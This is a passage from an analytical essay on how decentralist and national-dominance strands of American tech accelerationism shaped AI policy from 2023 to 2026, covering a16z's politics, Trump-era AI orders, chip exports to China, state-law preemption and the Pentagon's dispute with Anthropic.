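The claim is more convincing about commercial influence. Developers build products on models they can download for free, then become tied to those models through their tools and habits. But this helps whichever country publishes the best models. Andreessen told Cowen that the leading open-source AI company was Mistral, a French firm in which a16z had invested. He expected a bipolar world led by the United States and China, but said he would like a tripolar one with Europe fully involved. Seven months earlier, he had called for American and Western dominance. A supporter of American supremacy would not usually want a third pole, although European strength can count as Western strength.

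### The common opponents

Both strands had reasons to oppose President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used emergency powers to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than an ordinary start-up could afford. Decentralists feared that the burden would spread to smaller companies, while those who wanted American dominance feared that the order would cause delays.

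Andreessen at first reacted mildly to the order, telling Cowen that its direct commands were "quite benign" and that it was at least not an attempt to kill AI. But he objected that it invited about 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways. He preferred to regulate the uses of AI, pointing out that a new drug needs approval whether or not AI designed it. By July he and Horowitz were saying that federal agencies were preparing to hobble AI and other industries with investigations and threats.

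They directed as much anger at the large laboratories. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the alcohol ban on principle and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal alcohol. In AI, he argues, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open source. He argues that the bootleggers win, as he thinks big banks did when they ended up larger after Congress reformed finance in 2010. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that big companies wanted a barrier that nobody could pass without "fleets of lawyers".

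California's Senate Bill 1047 tested the theory that large laboratories want regulation to keep out rivals. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those who failed to. Under that theory, large laboratories should have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support only after lawmakers had weakened it. Large companies may still favour other rules.

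The two strands objected to the bill for different reasons. A company that publishes its model weights cannot control what others do with them, so the threat of lawsuits might deter it from publishing. Supporters of American dominance could say, as OpenAI did, that matters of national security belong to the federal government. Casado argued, according to Fortune (2024), that regulation of this kind would depart from 30 to 40 years of policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump, had supported the bill, so the coalition did not agree even on what to oppose.

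### The Little Tech Agenda

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that a16z would start giving money to politicians who shared its optimism about technology. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, counted nearly $50 million in political spending by the following July. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political committee, which spent $10 million against the California Democrat Katie Porter.

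On 5 July 2024 the firm published its programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, use "Little Tech" to mean start-ups, which they call the vanguard of "American technology supremacy". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Technology drives the economy and the armed forces, and the armed forces keep both safe.
2. Start-ups produce the most important new technology.
3. Big companies use regulation to stop start-ups from challenging them.
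4. Regulatory capture therefore weakens the United States as well as its small companies.

Andreessen and Horowitz's argument is the neatest combination of open competition and American supremacy from the period, because it turns a complaint about unfair competition into a threat to the nation. The claim of a national threat is its weak step. Two of their examples, Lockheed and SpaceX, relied heavily on government contracts, and they acknowledge that university, government and corporate laboratories also mattered.

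Their policies aim to promote both open competition and American supremacy. They want to remove the protection that rules give incumbents in health care, education and housing, and to stop regulators from pressing banks to drop start-ups. They also want new companies to rebuild the defence industry around autonomous weapons, and a government-wide effort to help American technology firms succeed against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". In 2023, however, Andreessen had said that start-ups should receive no government assistance.

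One of Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints, that regulators prevent big companies from buying start-ups, is at odds with open competition. Such sales pay the start-ups' investors, including firms like theirs, and encourage people to found more companies. But they also let big companies absorb possible rivals.

### Trump's promises

Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that they would back politicians of either party who supported start-ups. Eleven days later, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) compared the two candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes, and they chose Trump. They complained, among other things, about a lack of access. In an extract in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz says they had met Trump and several of Biden's senior officials, but had tried and failed to meet Biden. He adds that Gary Gensler, the chief regulator of financial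 markets, had not met them despite at least half a dozen requests.

Andreessen supported Democrats for president from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump committees. It also lists Musk, David Sacks, Joe Lonsdale of Palantir and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril among Trump's supporters in 2024.

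The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order and to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". A more detailed plan leaked the week of the party's convention. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), allies of Trump were drafting an executive order to launch "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, immediately review burdensome regulations, and create industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

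Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a group led by former Trump officials, had helped with the draft. The institute said the draft was not its official position, and the campaign said that only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy. The draft is therefore evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted, not a campaign promise.

| Promise or proposal | What decentralists could like | What supporters of American dominance could like |
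|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's AI order | Less risk of costly rules for small developers | Less delay for the leading laboratories |
| AI rooted in free speech | Less official pressure on what models may produce | Little directly |
| Support for cryptocurrency | Money that no single institution controls | A strong American industry |
| More energy for AI | Cheaper computing | An answer to China's power supply |
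| Military "Manhattan Projects" | Contracts for new defence companies | Faster progress in weapons |
| Industry-led agencies | Fewer government officials in charge | Protection against foreign spies |

Repeal was the easiest promise to agree on, because it did not require deciding what would replace the order. The military projects were harder to reconcile with open competition. The original Manhattan Project was secret and had one customer, which is why Khosla had used it as an argument against open source four months earlier. The Washington Post expected military spending on AI to benefit companies that already had Pentagon contracts, such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale.

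Industry-led agencies should also have worried decentralists. If the largest laboratories supplied the experts and wrote the tests, they could keep out competitors, as Andreessen had warned. But in the summer of 2024 the agencies existed only in a draft, and few people had reason to argue about who would run them.

### Contemporaries who saw the tension

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) read the Little Tech Agenda as a sign of a wider change. In *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, he argues that technology companies had gone within a few years from promising a better world for everyone to promising to make the world safe for America. This was partly a return to their origins. Lockheed's missile business was Silicon Valley's biggest employer for decades, and Fairchild sold chips for use in rockets and missiles.

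Farrell saw that big companies could use the language of national strength just as easily as small ones. Mark Zuckerberg had already presented Facebook as an American champion against Chinese rivals when Congress was considering antitrust action against the company. The appeal to national strength that Andreessen and Horowitz use to support open competition can therefore also be used against it, since an official who believes that America needs champions may protect the incumbents the two want to unseat.

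He also explained why a16z might dislike the leading laboratories. Venture capitalists hope to fund a start-up that will dominate its industry, but AI start-ups cannot afford to train the largest models and must depend on companies that can. Andreessen admitted his firm's self-interest. Farrell thought it would be a mistake either to ignore that interest or to treat the ideology as mere cynicism. This seems right, since Andreessen held most of these opinions before he endorsed anyone.

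Vitalik Buterin made a related objection from inside the decentralist camp. He published his warning about "pro-crypto" politicians on 17 July, the day after the a16z endorsement. He argued that money is only one of several areas in which decentralised networks protect freedom (Fortune, 2024). CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns against supporting politicians solely based on their pro-crypto stance* reports that he was particularly concerned about a lack of support for internationalism. Trump was due to speak at a Bitcoin conference the following week, where the organiser expected him to set out a vision for the *American* Bitcoin industry.

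Buterin named no candidate but advised voters to ask whether a pro-crypto politician was "in it for the right reasons". Jake Chervinsky, chief lawyer of a cryptocurrency investment firm, replied in DL News (2024) that this was too clever, and that good policy simply requires electing pro-crypto candidates. Chervinsky has a point where the aim is to repeal one rule, because a politician's motives make no difference to a repeal. Motives matter later, in cases that nobody discussed during the campaign. For example, a president who supports open technology for America's benefit may restrict it when it helps China.

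### Andreessen's account of the Biden meetings

After Trump won, Andreessen described his meetings with Biden's officials in much darker terms than he had used about the order in January. He told Joe Rogan in November that officials wanted to control AI through regulatory capture. When Rogan asked what you do after such a meeting, Andreessen answered that you endorse Donald Trump. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the administration wanted two or three large companies to work closely with the government, and that officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, which were "not going to be allowed" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). He said that when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics, officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

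Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, denied that any such plan existed. TechCrunch reports that he told Weiss he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies, but had never heard officials propose letting only a few firms build AI and then controlling those firms. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he also rejects the charge of regulatory capture, saying he wanted rules only for new and untested work at the frontier.

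Altman is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the chosen companies. But by then he and other technology leaders were giving money to Trump's inauguration, so he had little to gain from defending Biden. The two men may also have been in different meetings. The plan Andreessen described does not match Biden's public record. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Perhaps an official predicted that only a few companies could afford frontier models, and Andreessen mistook the prediction for a policy.

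Whatever the officials said, the story could unite accelerationists only while the planners were Democrats. Aschenbrenner recommended roughly the same arrangement, with a few companies working closely with the state on research the government keeps secret. It also resembles the "Manhattan Projects" in the draft by Trump's allies. Decentralists reject that arrangement under any president, but accelerationists who want American supremacy may object only to the people in charge.

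Andreessen's view of power made him a less reliable decentralist than his economics suggested. He told Weiss that America is an oligarchy, as every society in history has been. He took the idea from the political theorist James Burnham, who argued that a small elite can organise itself and a large majority cannot. When Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or had seen the corruption of the old oligarchy and decided to join a new one, he answered "Both." By then he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida.

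## The two strands in government, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This fulfilled the one campaign promise that accelerationists of every kind had wanted, but he then had to replace the order. Over the next twelve months his administration promoted open-weight models, allowed chip sales to China, threatened to sue states over their AI laws and took a 10% stake in Intel. The declared aim of nearly all these actions was American dominance. Decentralists got several policies they liked, mostly because officials thought those policies would help America win.

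Three days after the repeal, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order credits free markets and entrepreneurs with the American lead, but does not mention open models or competition among American companies. It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. Those mainly responsible were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; the national security adviser; and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto.

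Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher writing in UnHerd that April, saw three factions competing for influence: accelerationists from Silicon Valley, national security hawks, and populists who distrusted the project. He divided the hawks into those who wanted to "Accelerate America" and those who wanted to obstruct China. He thought the accelerationists had the most power and predicted that they would increasingly describe regulation as surrender to China.

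### What DeepSeek proved

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, one of the best such models then available, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights under terms that allowed commercial use. It had said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

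R1 gave decentralists their best evidence yet. A fairly small company had nearly matched the leaders and given the model away, which weakened the objection that only a handful of giants could afford to compete. R1 also showed those who wanted American supremacy that the US lead was much shorter than they had believed. Sacks later said that people had thought Chinese models were years behind and then realised they were only months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Marc Andreessen drew both conclusions within three days, calling R1 "a profound gift to the world" and then "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had frightened the United States into the space race.

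The computer scientist Andrew Ng explained how the two conclusions fit together. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, published that July, Ng (2025) observed that the best closed models were American but the best open models were Chinese, ahead of those from Google and Meta. American laboratories keep their methods secret, so knowledge spreads between them slowly, through companies hiring each other's researchers at great expense. Chinese companies publish their models, undercut each other's prices and poach each other's staff and customers. Ng expected this competition to put many of them out of business and make the survivors stronger.

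This is close to the process Guillaume Verdon and bayeslord recommended in 2022, but it was happening under the government that other accelerationists most wanted to beat. It supports Verdon and bayeslord's claim that competition speeds up progress. It also shows that an authoritarian state can permit fierce competition among companies without giving up power over its citizens.

### Vance in Paris

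Vice President JD Vance gave the new government's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He begins by saying he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Much of what follows is the decentralist case. He says restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents, and that when a huge company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He promises to keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers" on a level playing field, borrowing "little tech" from a16z, which uses it to mean start-ups.

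His plans for the rest of the world were different. The most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, with chips designed and made there. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and Washington would block adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Other countries could be partners as long as they did not tighten "the screws" on American technology companies.

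That last demand fits poorly with his attack on incumbents. Vance was right that European privacy law is expensive for small companies, some of which block European users. But he also objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply only to platforms with more than 45 million European users. He was therefore protecting the largest American companies, whose influence he was promising to restrain at home.

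*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try things without first seeking official approval. Hausenloy noticed how many groups Vance had tried to please, promising deregulation to investors, the defeat of America's adversaries to hawks, and "a seat at the table" to workers.

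### The Action Plan's case for openness

Trump presented the AI Action Plan on 23 July at an event hosted partly by All-In, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the day as a victory lap for the accelerationists and named Sacks, Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former a16z partner, as the officials pressing their case.

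In The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was by then the acting national security adviser, write that the country is in a race for global dominance, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards. The passage on open models depends on this idea. It gives four reasons to want them:

1. Start-ups can use them without depending on the company that sells a closed model.
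2. Businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside supplier.
3. Researchers need access to the weights for rigorous experiments.
4. Open models could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value".

The first three reasons are decentralist, and a Chinese model would satisfy them about as well as an American one. Only the fourth explains why the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values". Openness therefore serves the Plan's main goal as long as foreigners adopt the American models and Chinese laboratories do not gain too much from them. The Plan has no rule for cases in which those laboratories do gain too much. Because it lets developers choose between open and closed release, decentralists get the freedom to publish but no guarantee that any developer will release an open model.

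Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried about how much China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Their colleagues prevailed in July, but the two sides still disagreed.

The Plan's most practical help for small developers concerns computing power. Companies that want a large number of chips must often sign long contracts with the big cloud providers, so the White House proposed a financial market in computing, like those for oil or wheat. At $2 per chip per hour, a start-up that needs 1,000 chips for two weeks would pay about $670,000 if it could buy exactly that, but about $17.5 million if the supplier required a one-year contract. Such a market would let many more companies experiment, though they would not own the chips and most would still be unable to train a frontier model.

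Other parts of the programme favour large companies. *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* (Cooper, Klapper and colleagues, 2025) summarises the orders Trump signed at the same event. One speeds up permits for data centres with at least $500 million of committed investment. Another has the Commerce Department choose "full-stack" export packages of chips, models and applications, assembled by industry consortia, and support them with loans and diplomacy. Small companies can join a consortium, but officials decide which consortia receive support.

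The security chapters, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, are the clearest victory for the national-dominance strand. The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, automate their routine work and have data centres that can resist the most capable foreign spies. It proposes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also wants government experts to work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

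Cooper and colleagues describe a third order, which requires that any language model federal agencies buy be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Accelerationists had long complained about officials who police speech, but under this order officials would judge which models are neutral, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to please them.

### Selling chips to China or withholding them

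The Plan calls a failure to meet foreign demand for American technology, including chips, an "unforced error", but it also says that denying adversaries computing power is a matter of national security. Everybody in the administration could accept both statements when the customers were allies, but selling chips to China divided people who all wanted America to win.

Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the whole world to depend on the American AI stack of chips, cloud services, models and applications. This was Andreessen's 2023 idea of dominance, in which America wins because everyone uses its products. Their opponents used "dominance" as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, to mean a gap in capability, which narrows when an American product strengthens the rival, however well that product sells.

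The two strands first fought over exports to countries other than China. The Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule in its last week. The rule limited sales of AI chips to more than 150 countries, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* says it would also have been the first American export control on model weights, though open weights were exempt. Companies had to comply from 15 May. On 9 May, Sacks wrote that the rule had to go if America was to win the race, as Klimasinska (2025) reported in *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*.

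Four days later the government dropped the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". At the same time, the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Trump was in Riyadh that day, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Saudi-backed companies announced partnerships worth billions of dollars with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others.

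The repeal let more countries obtain advanced computing, which spreads power in one sense. But the buyers depend on American suppliers and on the US government's continued goodwill, and the largest supplier already dominated the market. The repeal also departed from Aschenbrenner's plan for an alliance of democracies. He had specifically warned against putting critical data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships.

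Exports to China came next and involved two Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay within Biden's controls. The H200 is a full-strength chip one generation behind the newest, with roughly six times the H20's processing power.

| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government blocks H20 sales to China | Nvidia needs a licence for each sale |
| July 2025 | It reverses the decision | Nvidia and AMD expect licences for their weakened chips |
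| August 2025 | It asks for a share of the proceeds | 15% of revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | Trump approves the H200 | 25% to the government, approved customers only, no newer chips |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues the H200 rule | Case-by-case licences, with shipments capped at half of American sales |

Officials defended the July reversal as a way to weaken Huawei. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). The economic adviser Kevin Hassett argued in an interview quoted by Semafor that China would otherwise make its own chips and might jump ahead, because its companies would have the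 Chinese market to themselves.

The addiction would work mainly through software. Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* lists this dependence on CUDA among the best reasons to sell. While Chinese engineers are working in CUDA, they are not improving Huawei's alternative.

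Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy in Trump's first White House, replied in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025). They pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the chip ban his company's biggest challenge, and that an executive at the Chinese company Tencent had expected the H20 ban to widen the American lead. China's army had tried to buy Nvidia chips for weapons, including robot dogs. Demand for AI chips exceeded supply, so each one made for China could leave an American customer waiting. They also cited Nortel and Lucent, telecoms companies that bet on the Chinese market and then lost to Chinese competitors that had absorbed their expertise.

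Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Pottinger and Tobin write that the H20 was instrumental in DeepSeek's success, but DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market. A company that sells finished chips also gives away less know-how than one that builds factories with local partners. The testimony they cite from Chinese executives is harder to dismiss, because the executives had no obvious reason to make American policy look good.

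Whether selling Nvidia chips to China hurts Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power this year and Huawei can produce 30. If Nvidia sells them 40, China has 70 units instead of 30, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Nvidia takes business from Huawei only after selling more than 70 units, and by then China has all the computing power it wants.

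The result changes if Huawei can produce 90. Then 40 units from Nvidia would displace 30 of Huawei's, assuming that buyers prefer Nvidia, and China's total would rise only from 90 to 100. Sacks's policy therefore makes sense if Huawei can nearly supply the Chinese market, but if it can't, the sales add far more to China's computing power. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s in 2024. On those figures China was closer to the first case, in which Huawei falls well short of demand, and the opponents of sales had the better argument for the time being. The sales bring the benefit from CUDA in both cases, but that benefit comes slowly, while China gets the extra computing power at once.

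The plan to get China addicted to American chips also depended on Chinese companies continuing to buy them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that Washington could not return to the situation of 2022, because the controls had already pushed Beijing towards self-reliance. Soon after the July reversal, the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, and then discouraged companies from ordering the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October, of which the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

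Trump nevertheless went much further on 8 December and approved sales of the H200 to China. According to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei, and Trump settled on the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered comparable systems. The performance of Huawei's systems is a poor guide to how much China gains from the H200. Ng notes that Huawei's best system links 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72, so Huawei can match one Nvidia system and still be unable to build many.

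Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded hawks' alarm at the decision. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, thought it was "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China already had the engineers and the electricity. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that Chinese commentators were also divided, over whether to buy H200s and advance quickly or refuse them and protect their own chip industry.

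Both supporters and opponents of the chip sales criticized the revenue shares. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supported the sales because they take money from Chinese competitors and pay for American research, but opposed the fee because it reduces the money available for that research. On sales of $10 billion, a 25% fee takes $2.5 billion that Nvidia could have spent on its next chip. Pottinger and Tobin objected that the government was making money from what was supposed to be a security restriction, which could give officials a financial reason to approve dangerous sales.

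Decentralists had no obvious side in this dispute. Free trade in chips appeals to them, but this trade required the president's permission, and he chose the product, the customers and what to charge for his approval.

### Fifty sets of rules

The two strands agreed about state AI laws but still lost in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors opposed it because they wanted to keep their powers. Populists in Trump's party, the third of Hausenloy's factions, also helped defeat it because they had no wish to protect technology companies.

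Sacks continued to campaign against a "patchwork" of state rules, as Fortune (2025) reported, and in December Trump acted without Congress. In an order signed on 11 December and printed in the Federal Register (2025), he argued that fifty state regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and that the country is in a race for supremacy. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband fund. Officials also had to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

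An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband funds. A state that doubted its chances in court, or needed the funds, might back down before a judge ruled on its law.

The argument about start-ups is sound for laws that apply to everyone. If each state's rules cost $100,000 a year to follow, all fifty would cost $5 million, which is half the revenue of a $10 million company but negligible for Google. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order criticizes by name, applies to many ordinary businesses. But blocking California's new law on frontier models, signed that September, would mainly help the largest laboratories, because the law covers only developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million.

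Preemption also moves power from fifty governments to one. Verdon and bayeslord had wanted many jurisdictions to try different rules and compete for members, and the states are the closest thing the country has to that. A decentralist can defend preemption by pointing out that a company selling online must obey all fifty states' rules at once, so it cannot really choose among them. That is a good reason to apply each state's rules only to companies based there, which would keep the variety, but Trump's officials wanted a single national standard.

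### The state as shareholder and scientist

On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, the only American company trying to both design and manufacture the most advanced chips. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, mostly with grants that Congress had intended as subsidies and Intel had not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The deal followed the Action Plan's call a month earlier for a strong return for the taxpayer on chip subsidies.

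The deal could reduce concentration in chip manufacturing, the part of the industry with the fewest competitors. A healthy Intel would give chip designers an American alternative to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. But the government now regulated Intel's exports, bought its products, taxed its rivals' imports and owned a tenth of it. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his past investments in China, so the government could influence him even without a director on Intel's board.

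Those in the national-dominance strand considered this a reasonable trade-off for a domestic supply of chips. It is difficult to defend on the principles of Andreessen's 2023 essay, in which he asked the government not to assist start-ups or protect big companies. A start-up that makes chips now competes against a company whose success benefits the Treasury.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, and to use it to train AI systems to form hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one national problem, in a field such as nuclear energy, biotechnology or new materials. By 18 December it had signed agreements with 24 organisations,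 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Unlike Aschenbrenner's government project, the mission did not merge the laboratories or move their researchers to a secure site, and the companies kept control of their best models. It gathers a great deal of public data on one platform, and how far it spreads power depends on who may use that platform. If university scientists and small companies get time on it, they can do work that only the largest laboratories could otherwise afford. If access goes mainly to the 24 partners, the public data will strengthen companies that are already ahead.

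### Verdon's standard

The accelerationists in the White House came from venture capital and earlier Republican politics, and none had founded e/acc. A month before the inauguration, Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, discussed in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) how to make artificial general intelligence arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single company or government. The interview's title asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the constitutional right to own guns. The idea is that citizens with their own AI would be harder to oppress.

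By this standard, the new government did well on speed, but its record on companies was mixed. At the launch of the Action Plan, Trump said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia to create more competition, until he learned how hard that would be. He then praised Huang, who was in the room. Three months later, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

The policies of 2025 increased government control over AI, contrary to what Verdon wanted. The government acquired a share in a chip manufacturer, a say in the political neutrality of models, and a cut of export sales that it could permit or forbid. The Pentagon was to have priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. Citizens received no corresponding right to computing power or to a model. The policies only encouraged companies that might choose to provide them.

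## The dispute over federal control of model releases, January–August 2026

In 2026 the federal government began to decide who could use particular AI models. Officials cited national security, which accelerationists had until then treated as a reason to move faster. The dispute began with a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means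 of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the two uses for different reasons. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons, given how grave a mistake might be. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law would not prevent them. New legislation might remove that objection, but better models would not. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

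On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

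Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that he could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work. No American company had received this designation before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

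OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon made their own agreements with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said he wanted every AI company on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. Under that policy the Pentagon would have several suppliers, but they could compete only on price and quality, not on the limits they set. On 5 June a national security directive extended the policy to other agencies, requiring them to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

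### Whether a supplier may refuse

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, supported the Pentagon. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he argues that a defence company that applies criteria beyond the law in deciding whom it will work with favours a "corporatocracy" over democracy, because voters elect the government but not chief executives. He says this holds whoever is president. His example is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, which he thinks could have led to a world where executives had more power over foreign policy than the president.

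His argument would be strong against a company with no rivals. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and two of them quickly agreed to his terms. Maven also continued after Google withdrew, because Palantir took it over. A company that the government can replace so easily does not control foreign policy. Luckey's principle also does not justify the punishment. It supports the Pentagon's right to decide how to fight and to buy from somebody else, and Amodei disputed neither. It does not give the government the right to forbid a contractor to use Claude for unrelated commercial work.

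Alex Karp of Palantir was more worried about what the public would do to the industry. In early March, he warned of nationalisation at a16z's American Dynamism Summit. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, quotes him predicting a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree on nothing except taking over the technology companies. This prediction does not show that Hegseth's terms were right. Gioino also points out that Palantir had a lot to lose from the quarrel. It builds the best available models into its defence software, and a ban on Claude would force it to rebuild that software mid-contract.

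Anthropic's supporters included groups that usually side with business against regulators. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also lists Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. Neither belongs to the accelerationist movement, but both have long opposed the kind of government pressure on companies that decentralists fear.

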